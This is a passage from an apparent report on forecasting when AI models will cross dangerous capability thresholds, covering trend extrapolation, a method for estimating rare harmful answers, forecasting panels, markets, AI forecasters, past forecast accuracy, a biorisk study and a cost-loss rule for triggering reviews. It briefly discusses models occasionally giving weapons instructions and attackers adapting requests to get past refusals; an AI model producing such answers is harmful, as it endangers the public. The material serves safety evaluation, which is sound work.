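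The formula produces a date, but the trigger depends on a probability. Suppose a company's best model has a 15-hour horizon and the doubling time is 131 days. Reaching 40 hours would take 1.4 more doublings, or about 185 days, which is outside the rule's 90-day window. The chance of crossing within the window depends on how uncertain that estimate is. If forecasters see a two-in-three chance that the true wait is within a factor of 1.5 of 185 days, the probability of a crossing within 90 days is about 4%. With a factor of two, it is about 15%. Both figures assume a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The expected date is the same in each case, but only the second forecast would start a review at the 10% level. A company's estimate of its own uncertainty therefore deserves as much scrutiny as its central forecast.

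### Rare behaviour after release

Some of the most serious failures are too rare to appear in a test. A model might refuse a thousand requests for weapons instructions in testing, then provide them once among the billions of requests it receives after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to estimate this risk from the thousand refusals.

A model can give different answers to the same request, so one that almost always refuses may still have a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues estimate this chance, which they call the elicitation probability, by making the same request many times. For a specific harmful answer, they can calculate it with less computation from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word.

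Next they look at the requests with the highest elicitation probabilities. They convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

If a fraction 1/n of all requests have a score of at least ψ, then for large n the relationship is approximately a straight line:

log(1/n) = aψ + b

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extends the line to larger values of n. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large observations, gives reasons to expect this pattern.

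Suppose the worst request in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, or 10^−6, and the worst in 1,000 has a chance of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and under the straight-line rule it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in requests. The worst request in 10,000 would then have a chance of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. A developer could calculate the 1.7% estimate without seeing any harmful answers.

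Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They generated 100,000 requests for each substance so that they could forecast from a small sample and check the forecast on a larger one. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a range of sample sizes, their method gave too low a figure 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates matter more here because they would reassure a developer that ought to be worried.

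A factor of ten is a fairly wide margin, though, and could easily separate an acceptable risk from an unacceptable one. The fit also depends on only ten requests, so an unusual sample can distort it. Because checking the forecasts is expensive, Jones and colleagues tested them only up to a thousandfold increase in scale, whereas a developer might have to extrapolate from thousands of requests to billions.

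The method also assumes that people will make the same kinds of requests after release as testers did before it. But attackers learn which requests fail and try something else. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast after release with the requests that users make.

Many small risks can also add up to a large one. The chance of at least one harmful answer to n requests is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

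where p₁ to pₙ are the elicitation probabilities of the individual requests. If a million requests each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%. A trigger for this kind of risk therefore has to state how many requests the forecast covers. It applies best to a review before release, when the developer already has the model and wants to know what wider use would reveal.

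### Panels and prediction markets

Some thresholds have no series of measurements to extend. Nobody has a monthly record of how much AI models help real terrorists, for example, so a forecast about it has to rely on judgment. Panels collect that judgment systematically. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people and AI systems predict events, runs one called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). FRI's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year survey that collects monthly forecasts from over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate forecasting record) and 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists and economists, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

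Each round, or "wave", covers related topics. In the fourth, described in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, FRI asked about AI research, company valuations, hiring and data centre construction. It wanted to learn whether panelists expected AI's help with AI research to cause an explosion in capabilities. A company could use the same design for a forecast trigger by asking a smaller panel every month about the company's threshold.

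Even an experienced organisation can word a question badly. FRI revised its report after readers found an error involving a LEAP question that asked panelists to predict what the panel would later conclude. Such questions are useful when no objective test exists, but it is easy to mistake a forecast that 30% of panelists will say a threshold has passed for a 30% chance that it has.

The choice of panelists may matter less than people expect. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, FRI reports that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions, so a company has little reason to exclude either group. Experts may know about unpublished results, while superforecasters have more practice at turning evidence into probabilities.

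Letting panelists talk to one another should also help. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, argues in *Not So Fast* that discussion and revision are essential to its method, and cites randomised trials in which teams consistently beat individuals. But hiring a team of superforecasters to work on a problem costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The invented rule requires an update within a week of new test results, so the company following it would need a standing panel.

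Prediction markets can react faster. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 12 cents suggests a probability of about 12%. Traders who think the price is wrong can profit by correcting it. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

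Markets work well only if enough people trade. Abaluck notes that every contract needs its own active traders, and few members of the public would trade on a particular laboratory's score on a biology test. A single trader could then move the price a long way, which is a serious weakness if a price above 10 cents would start a costly review. Abaluck suggests that laboratories run internal markets and give employees money that they must use to trade. This would bring in people who have seen the unpublished results, but they would also have a stake in what happens to the company.

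Markets are particularly poor at pricing unlikely events far in the future. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening within a year and its contract costs 2 cents. A trader who bets against it must put up 98 cents to earn an average of 1 cent, a lower return than many savings accounts offer. The price could therefore stay at twice the true probability. Conditional questions, such as the chance of an attack if a company releases a model, are also difficult because the market must refund everyone if the release never happens. A narrow capability question with a 90-day deadline avoids both problems but still needs traders.

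### Language models as forecasters

AI systems can now make forecasts quickly and cheaply enough to update them every day. The best systems combine several models. FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes how the British startup Cassi does this. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards what is old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces a final probability.

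ForecastBench is FRI's ongoing test of such systems. Its "market" questions come from prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket, and software generates its "dataset" questions from sources such as economic statistics and records of armed conflict. All the questions are about events that haven't happened yet. This makes the test more reliable than a backtest, which asks about past events whose outcomes may already be in a model's training data. FRI waits 50 days after a system's first forecasts before ranking it on the main leaderboard.

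The score is a version of the Brier score that takes account of how hard the questions were. Epoch AI explains that FRI converts it to a scale on which 100% is perfect and an uninformed guess gets 50%. A calculation in *The Copier Line* gives the formula:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A Brier score of 0.09 therefore becomes 70. Lightning Rod Labs, which built the AI system that placed fourth in July 2026, reports in *AI reaches human superforecaster range* that the system scored 67.7, while the superforecasters' median still ranked first with 69.3.

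FRI announced the same month that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Tests of whether superforecasters were more accurate gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system and values between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These values are too high to show that the superforecasters were better, but with this much uncertainty a modest gap could easily go unnoticed, so they don't show that the AI systems were equally good.

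The human data in this comparison are weak. FRI last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the models and the superforecasters have answered different questions, and FRI must estimate how hard each set was. *The Copier Line* counts only 57 resolved market questions for the superforecasters, although these carry as much weight in the overall score as their 521 dataset questions. Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to revise their answers. But a commenter on *How well can large language models predict the future* points out that FRI compares single models with the median of a human crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member. FRI planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

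Metaculus has more recent evidence from questions that both professional forecasters and AI "bots" answer each season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the top ten bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, down from 1.25 points in spring 2026 and about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. It is unclear from the summer result which side was better (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still finished above every bot. In the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest that ended in September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

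These results concern forecasting in general, but a trigger would need forecasts about AI. Astral Codex Ten reports that human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Forecasters usually start with how often similar events have happened and adjust slightly, which may work badly in a field that changes this fast. According to FRI's researchers, asking an AI forecaster to assume rapid progress doesn't fix this, because the system raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what rapid progress would imply for each question.

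AI forecasters may also rely on existing human forecasts. In an earlier FRI analysis that Good Judgment cites, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen, so it was nearly copying them. Few dangerous capabilities have a market price to copy, so a good score on market questions might not carry over to forecasts of those capabilities.

It is also unclear how well AI systems answer conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten reports that FRI found about a year ago that they did significantly worse on them. Cassi disagrees about its own system. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461*, the company is confident in its conditional forecasts and already sells them to institutions. FRI is studying related questions with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens. This evidence matters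 more for Abaluck's proposed regulatory trigger than for the 40-hour rule, because the trigger depends on conditional forecasts.

Abaluck would give AI forecasters read-only access to each laboratory's code, training runs and research notes. ForecastBench can't test the effect of this access, but knowing the results of a half-finished training run could well improve a forecast more than a small advantage in general forecasting skill would. Several systems would independently forecast dangerous events one, three, six and twelve months ahead. Abaluck still wants superforecasters to contribute, though less often, until researchers confirm that the AI systems match them.

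### Combining forecasts

When several forecasters answer the same question, the company has to combine their answers into one number. For example, the five forecasters in the invented rule might give 3%, 4%, 8%, 15% and 40%.

| Method | Result | Does a review start at 10%? |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 8% | No |
| Average of the odds on a logarithmic scale | 9.6% | No |
| Simple average | 14% | Yes |
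| Average with 40% of the weight on the last forecaster and 15% on each of the others | 20.5% | Yes |

The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest answer is. That is sensible if the fifth forecaster is careless or wants to force a review, but it is a problem if that person is the only one who has seen the latest test results. With a simple average, one alarmed forecaster can trigger a review. Since missing a danger is much worse than holding an unnecessary review, there is a reasonable case for using the average, or for having the forecasters share their evidence before giving final answers. The company should write its chosen method into the rule before anyone sees the answers.

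Weighting by record gives more influence to people or systems that have been accurate before. Selection can make a large difference. In Wilson's summer results, a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind the professionals, while a team of the top ten finished 0.26 behind. But the best performers in any contest owe part of their success to luck. Abaluck allowed for this in his analysis of ForecastBench by using only earlier results to choose the model expected to do best in each round. A company should likewise set its weights before the questions resolve.

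A record can also help correct new forecasts. If events that a panel rated at 10% have happened 20% of the time, its odds were too low by a factor of 2.25. Multiplying the odds on a new 5% forecast by 2.25 gives 11%, enough to start a review. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* describes a more elaborate version for an AI forecaster. It adjusts for each source of questions separately, because a single correction can spoil extreme forecasts that were already accurate. Both approaches need dozens of resolved forecasts.

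Companies that track several dangers also need a rule for combining their probabilities into one figure. Abaluck suggests that this figure might be the highest of the separate probabilities. With five dangers at 6% each, it would be 6%, although the chance that at least one occurs would be 27% if they were independent. One powerful new model could cross several thresholds together, so the true chance would probably lie between 6% and 27%.

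### Matching the method to the threshold

The best forecasting method depends mainly on whether the threshold has a history of measurements. For each of five thresholds, the table lists a suggested main method and evidence that could reveal errors in that method's forecasts.

| Threshold | Main method | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| A 40-hour time horizon | Trend extrapolation, using at least two data periods | Forecasters who have seen unreleased models |
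| A 90% score on a set of hacking challenges | The two-step method of Pimpale and colleagues, with the best scaffolding | Partial progress on harder challenges |
| Any harmful answer in a stated number of requests | The method of Jones and colleagues | Testers who change their requests when the model refuses |
| Substantial help for a novice making a weapon | A panel of biologists, security specialists and superforecasters | Laboratory studies with novices |
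| AI doubling the pace of AI research | A panel with access to company data | Trends in several capability measures |

AI forecasters are most useful between panel meetings, when they can estimate how much a new test result should change the panel's last forecast. Prediction markets are better suited to public events that affect the forecast, such as the date of a rival's next release.

A company may have to change its forecasting method when it changes how it trains its models. Past scores would then be a poor guide until it had tested a few models of the new kind, and the people running the training would probably know more than anyone could learn from the trend in those scores. In the meantime, the company could give its panel the early results and use the old trend only as a comparison.

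## How accurate capability forecasts have been

People have published dated forecasts of AI capabilities for several years, and many of the dates have now passed. Forecasters have predicted some test scores fairly well a year ahead, but they have done badly at predicting dates several years away. They have both overestimated and underestimated how AI affects people, and nobody can yet check their estimates of the chance of a disaster.

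### Test scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark, MATH, consists of problems from mathematics contests, and the record on it at the time was 6.9%.

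Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports the first results. The forecasters had predicted 12.7% on MATH for June 2022, and the record reached 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, they predicted 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results lay far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions, so the forecasts were overconfident as well as too low. The forecasters also underestimated progress on a video benchmark, though by less, but overestimated it on the fourth benchmark, which tests whether models can classify images altered to fool them.

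Hypermind's software made the overconfidence worse by limiting how wide a distribution people could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought the MATH result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score, with no such limit. The June 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

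Timing made the MATH miss look larger. The 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed, and the previous record was about 7%. If the question had closed a day earlier, the same forecast would have been nearly six points too high. Records change only when someone publishes a better result, so the accuracy of a forecast for a single day depends partly on when results happen to come out.

Some forecasters did much better the following year. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own predictions for June 2023. The MATH record had reached 69.6% by then, and *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that this result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but were again far too low on MMLU. Steinhardt also found that he had foreseen most of the sources of improvement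 on MATH but had forgotten that developers would train future models on more data. He points out that two questions are a very small sample.

In a larger check, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to predict the best benchmark scores at the end of 2025. The table compares their median answers with the forecasts that Pimpale and colleagues made for January 2026 by fitting curves to data from earlier models. The medians come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches human experts. OSWorld tests simple computer tasks, and FrontierMath contains extremely hard mathematics problems.

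| Benchmark | Best score known at the time | Survey median | Pimpale and colleagues | Result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | No forecast | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | No forecast | 40.7% |

The survey was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, and its worst forecast was 20 points too low. A forecast of no progress would have been 47 points too low on Cybench and 48 on OSWorld, so the survey's forecasts were clearly informative.

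The forecasters' largest error was on Cybench, the hacking benchmark and the one most closely connected with a dangerous capability. Epoch AI read explanations from a few dozen respondents and found that some hadn't extended the existing trend. Many also thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny, so they were partly predicting what companies would publish rather than what models could do. A company can avoid this problem by basing its trigger on tests it has promised to run.

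Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for Cybench was 16 points too low, while their method's typical error on past data was 9.5 points. Their RE-Bench forecast was too low by 0.40. Both results fit their warning that the method ignored gains from extra computing power on each answer. The figures in the table assume the best public scaffolding, except on RE-Bench, where little work had gone into elicitation. With their own simple scaffolding, they predicted 54% on SWE-bench Verified. That forecast cannot fairly be compared with the 80.9% record, because scaffolding alone had raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from about 33% to 62.2%.

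Both sets of forecasts were too high on SWE-bench Verified, and faulty problems in the benchmark may be partly responsible. Epoch AI doubted this because other analyses had put the error rate at 5–10%. But OpenAI's 2026 audit found that at least 82 of the 500 problems were faulty, enough that a model that solved every problem correctly would score only about 84%. However, 87% of the problems were solved by at least one model in Epoch AI's own runs, so 84% wasn't a firm limit.

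*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast capability milestones and became an audit of the evidence for such forecasts. It concludes that a forecast date is meaningful only if the past scores are comparable and the stated uncertainty allows for changes in the test. Several 2025 results do not meet this standard. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and the RE-Bench result covers only five of seven tasks.

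The close match on FrontierMath was also partly due to chance. The 24% starting score was OpenAI's own figure for its o3 model. Epoch AI, whose tests decided the final result, measured o3 at 18.7% at most. Forecasts made before o3 had a median about 30% below the result and those made afterwards were about 10% too high, but combined they happened to be almost right.

More than a third of respondents also gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the result. Depending on the benchmark, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, which is good calibration for a fast-moving field. But all the ranges for a benchmark were checked against the same result, so this is closer to five tests of calibration than to several hundred.

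### Dates

A forecast that misses a score by some number of points can be years off about when AI will reach that score. For this comparison, the table adds two forecasts from other projects. One, from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, is about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. The other is from *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others in which AI speeds up AI research until machines far surpass people.

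| Milestone | Expected | Reached | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on MATH (Hypermind, 2021) | By June 2025 | June 2022 | About 3 years early |
| 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro (median LEAP expert) | End of 2030 | About the end of 2025 | About 5 years early |
| Expert level on RE-Bench (Pimpale and colleagues, February 2025) | December 2026 | By December 2025 | At least a year early |
| Speed-up of AI research that *AI 2027* described for early 2025 | Early 2025 | Late 2025 | Most of a year late |

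The LEAP experts expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 to be only 14%. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) notes that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The model was tested on problems published in the third quarter of 2025. Models could do worse on later problems, but FRI counts the best score so far, so the forecast was at least 19 points too low.

The RE-Bench forecast was a milder failure than the table suggests, because the result fell within Pimpale and colleagues' 95% interval. But that interval was almost eight years wide, so it was hard to get wrong and would be little help in staffing a safety team.

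*AI 2027*, for example, forecast faster progress than has occurred. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, later judged that AI was speeding up research in late 2025 about as much as the scenario had described for early 2025. That puts progress most of a year behind the forecast, but this is a rough estimate because the AI Futures Project is still very uncertain about the size of the speed-up. Part of the error was in judging how much AI was already helping when the scenario came out, which was before a METR study suggested that AI tools were slowing programmers down.

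In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, FRI asked forecasters when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and AI experts had given it 8.6%. Across this question and three about benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%.

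An event with a 2.3% chance does sometimes happen, and the four results are not independent failures, because the same general improvement in language models probably affected them all. Still, some forecasters had badly misjudged the field. In the tournament's first round, the superforecasters put only a 5% chance on a MATH score above 55% in 2024, and models passed that level by June 2023. Steinhardt suggests the AI experts may have done better simply because they had heard about the 50.3% result, which was then only weeks old.

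### The 2025 biorisk study

FRI's study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* deserves more attention than the benchmark contests because it links a capability forecast to an estimate of harm. It summarises the answers of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters. More than half of the experts had worked on both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had doctorates.

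FRI asked for the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. It then asked how that probability would change if AI systems achieved various test results in early 2026, and if governments and companies adopted certain safeguards.

| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
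| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same influenza ability, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The troubleshooting test, called the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), covers how to fix problems in laboratory work with viruses. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own experiments. SecureBio kept 322 after review, including 221 with an image. Virologists then answered questions from their own specialities to give a human score for comparison.

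Most participants did not expect AI to match the best of five teams of virologists on this test until after 2030. FRI and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 did so in April 2025, a few months after the survey, so the forecast was wrong by at least five years. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists averaged 22.1% in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of them on matched questions. FRI thinks AI had probably also met another of its conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

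As with *AI 2027*, some of the error came from misjudging what models could already do. SecureBio found that models had begun to outperform individual virologists in February 2024. If the panel had known this, it might have forecast a much earlier date for models to match a top team. An organiser could show forecasters the latest results and let them try the best model for an afternoon before asking for their forecasts.

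The late date also affected the 0.3% estimate. If p is the chance that AI matches the virologists in time, r₁ the risk if it does and r₀ the risk if it doesn't, then the overall risk should be

r = p × r₁ + (1 − p) × r₀

With an overall risk of r = 0.3% and a risk of r₁ = 1.5% if AI has the capability, the probability p of the capability can't exceed 20%. If the risk without the capability were 0.25%, p would be 4%. These figures are medians of separate answers, so they may not fit the equation exactly, but they suggest that the experts considered the overall risk low partly because they didn't expect the capability soon. Now that AI has it, the risk would be 1.5% by their conditional estimate, five times their overall estimate.

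After o3's result on the VCT, FRI asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a similar outbreak in 2028. Their median estimate of its probability was again 0.3%, although the first group had said such a result would raise its estimate. The later group was made up of different people, and FRI had broadened the event to include outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The later group may have thought the VCT mattered less than the first group had supposed, or it may have given too little weight to o3's result. Either way, a company shouldn't assume that forecasters will raise their estimates as they said they would.

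The experts' median estimate of the risk was slightly lower if an AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus than if it answered laboratory questions well, even though the first AI would be much closer to causing an epidemic. The experts may have read success on the VCT by early 2026 as a sign of very fast progress in general, or they may have been unable to distinguish reliably between risks of this size.

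The safeguards in the table include protection against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and a legal duty for sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The experts estimated that these safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. FRI also asked participants to assume that companies kept the leading models' weights closed.

Nobody can learn much about these probabilities by waiting. A year without an epidemic would be 99.7% likely if the risk were 0.3%, and 98.5% likely if it were 1.5%, so it would take about 190 such years in a row to favour the lower figure by ten to one. An epidemic in 2028 would favour the higher figure by five to one, but only if investigators could establish that people had caused it.

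### Effects on people

In another FRI project, forecasters overestimated what people could do with AI in a real laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. They had materials but little instruction. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. The main measure was the share of novices who completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus used in research.

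*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the 77 forecasters' predictions with the results.

| Group | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

About five people succeeded in one group and four in the other, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit or harm from the models. But a true success rate of 27% would very rarely produce only four successes. The forecasters overestimated the success rate in the group with four successes by almost 22 points, and the virologists by nearly 35.

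The trial lowered the forecasters' estimates of risk only slightly. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 reduced their estimate for 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected little change if the trial were repeated, predicting that 7% of the language-model group would succeed using 2026 models and 11% using 2030 models. They may have overcorrected, since four successes with mid-2025 models are weak evidence about models released five years later.

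The AI Digest survey included forecasts of AI's wider effects. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion. Respondents were given a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was several months old, but Epoch AI calculates that starting from a more recent figure of $6.4 billion and assuming threefold growth would still have produced a forecast of only $19.2 billion. Respondents overestimated how many Americans would name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem. They expected 2%, and about 0.6% did.

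Some of the survey's questions closely resemble the one a forecast trigger would use, because they asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings during 2025. The median probabilities were 60% for a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity, 65% for the same rise in model autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. All three ratings rose. The Brier score for the three answers is

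(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) / 3 ≈ 0.26

Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25. Three questions are far too few to show that these forecasters lacked skill, but the results give a company little reason for confidence in their forecasts. A fourth question, on persuasion, was not scored because OpenAI removed the category.

The biological rating also shows that a forecaster's record depends on which outcome is used to judge it. OpenAI's "high" level included models that gave people with basic training meaningful help in creating such a threat. The forecasters had underestimated AI's progress according to the company's rating, but overestimated it according to Active Site's trial. Both results can be correct because the rating and the trial covered different models and had different requirements.

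### Whether the errors lean one way

Forecasters have underestimated progress on benchmarks more often than they have overestimated it, though this tendency was weaker in 2025 than in 2022. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one measure of capability and finds that someone who extended the trend in September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated the rate of progress that followed. Some forecasters in 2026 have underestimated progress by more, including the AI Security Institute on its simulated company network and Ryan Greenblatt on the speed-up at Anthropic.

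Forecasters have erred in both directions about what people do with AI. They were too low on revenue and too high on novices' laboratory work and public concern. Correcting every AI forecast upward would therefore have improved some and made others worse. A company should correct a panel's forecasts using the panel's record on the same kind of question.

The choice of forecasters also matters. Superforecasters were less accurate than AI experts on the 2022 benchmark questions, but more accurate than virologists on the laboratory trial. One explanation is that superforecasters are sceptical about dramatic change in general. Their forecasts would then look better when AI falls short of expectations than when it exceeds them, even if they understood both subjects about equally well.

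Lists of famous misses exaggerate the tendency to underestimate AI, since people are more likely to remember a milestone that arrived years early than a bold prediction that failed. *2025 in AI predictions* collects public predictions, including several that overestimated progress. One was that an AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, by the end of 2025. The best score the collection's author found was 37.2%. The collection is also selective, because it includes only predictions its author happened to notice.

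Known errors in forecasts of dates have a less obvious bias: they include too many capabilities that arrived early. If experts expect a capability in 2031, the error is clear immediately if it arrives in 2025, but not until 2031 if it arrives in 2040. The virology and LiveCodeBench Pro results are both early arrivals. Question sets with a single deadline, such as the AI Digest survey about the end of 2025, avoid this bias because all the answers come due at the same time.

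Forecast errors aren't independent, because new methods such as reasoning models can raise scores on several benchmarks within months. If ten forecasts prove too low after such a change, all ten may reflect the same mistake about training methods.

### Short-range forecasts

The most accurate forecasts in this record were made about a year ahead, and the worst errors in dates came from forecasts of five years or more. A shorter period leaves less time for a new training method to appear. But the 38-point miss on MATH came from a forecast made less than a year in advance, so a short period doesn't guarantee accuracy. The forecasters had seen very few results on that benchmark, all of them low. By July 2022 they had an example of how quickly scores could rise.

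None of these contests used a window close to the 90 days in the hypothetical 40-hour rule. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with systematic tracking of forecasters' accuracy. Even with those tournaments, a company would have to find out for itself how accurate its panel is over three months. Forecasting over 90 days should be easier in that company forecasters may know which models are nearly ready, but harder in that a week's delay can change the answer, as it would have for MATH in 2022.

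In FRI's tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat either of two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was considerably more accurate but still didn't beat the trend rule. FRI explains that many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, such as renewable energy costs. The no-change rule would have done very badly on the 2025 AI benchmarks. A company could still run a trend forecast beside its panel and stop paying for the panel if it proves no more accurate over a few years.

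### What a benchmark forecast says about danger

Even a perfect forecast of a benchmark score can be a poor guide to how much harm a model could do. Barnett and Thiergart explain that a model that answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on more questions from the same set. Real attackers' tasks don't come from a test set, so the score may overstate or understate what they could do with the model. Epoch AI has a similar concern about RE-Bench, whose tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike research on a company's millions of lines of code.

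The clearest evidence comes from biology. In April 2025, a model beat 94% of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. In a trial with models from that summer, novices who could ask for such advice did no better in the laboratory than novices who couldn't. People who had seen only the test scores would probably have expected a large benefit, as most of the 77 forecasters did.

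That result is only somewhat reassuring. Active Site studied beginners, and a trained biologist might get much more from the same advice. Later models also do better on the VCT, and SecureBio reports that one unreleased model outperformed every human expert on it.

Forecasting skill doesn't settle how capability scores relate to danger. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, people's accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. The people who forecast the laboratory trial most accurately put the chance of a major outbreak in 2028 at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group, but estimates varied by far more than that within both groups.

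Laboratory trials may be a better basis for estimating danger, because they measure something closer to the harm. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with language models, compared with 5% without them. The median estimate of the outbreak risk rose to 0.7% in that scenario, and to 1.3% if half of the novices with language models succeeded. A company could use a benchmark forecast to decide when to pay for such a trial, which takes months to organise, and wait for the results before judging in its safety review how dangerous the model is.

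## Choosing the probability and lead time that trigger a review

The 10% trigger level in the 40-hour rule has been arbitrary so far. Weather forecasters have a standard method for choosing such a figure, the cost-loss rule, which compares the cost of acting with the loss that acting would prevent.

### The cost-loss rule

Ice on a road is one of the examples that Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, uses to explain the rule. A council can spend C on gritting the road, or do nothing and suffer a loss L if ice forms. If the probability of ice is p, doing nothing costs pL on average. Gritting is cheaper when

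p > C / L

This assumes that gritting prevents the whole loss. A safety review is less reliable, because reviewers may miss a danger or recommend safeguards that fail. If a review averts a share e of the loss, the average cost is C + p(1 − e)L with a review and pL without one. The company should therefore start a review when

p > C / (eL)

Suppose a review costs $20 million, including the delay to the model's release, and averts half of a $400 million loss. The trigger probability is then 20 / (0.5 × 400), or 10%. These figures are invented, but someone who chose 10% would have to believe that a review costs about a tenth of the loss it would avert.

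L has to be an average over what might happen after a model crosses a capability threshold, because crossing it isn't itself a disaster. For example, an L of $400 million could represent a 0.1% chance that an unreviewed model causes a $400 billion disaster.

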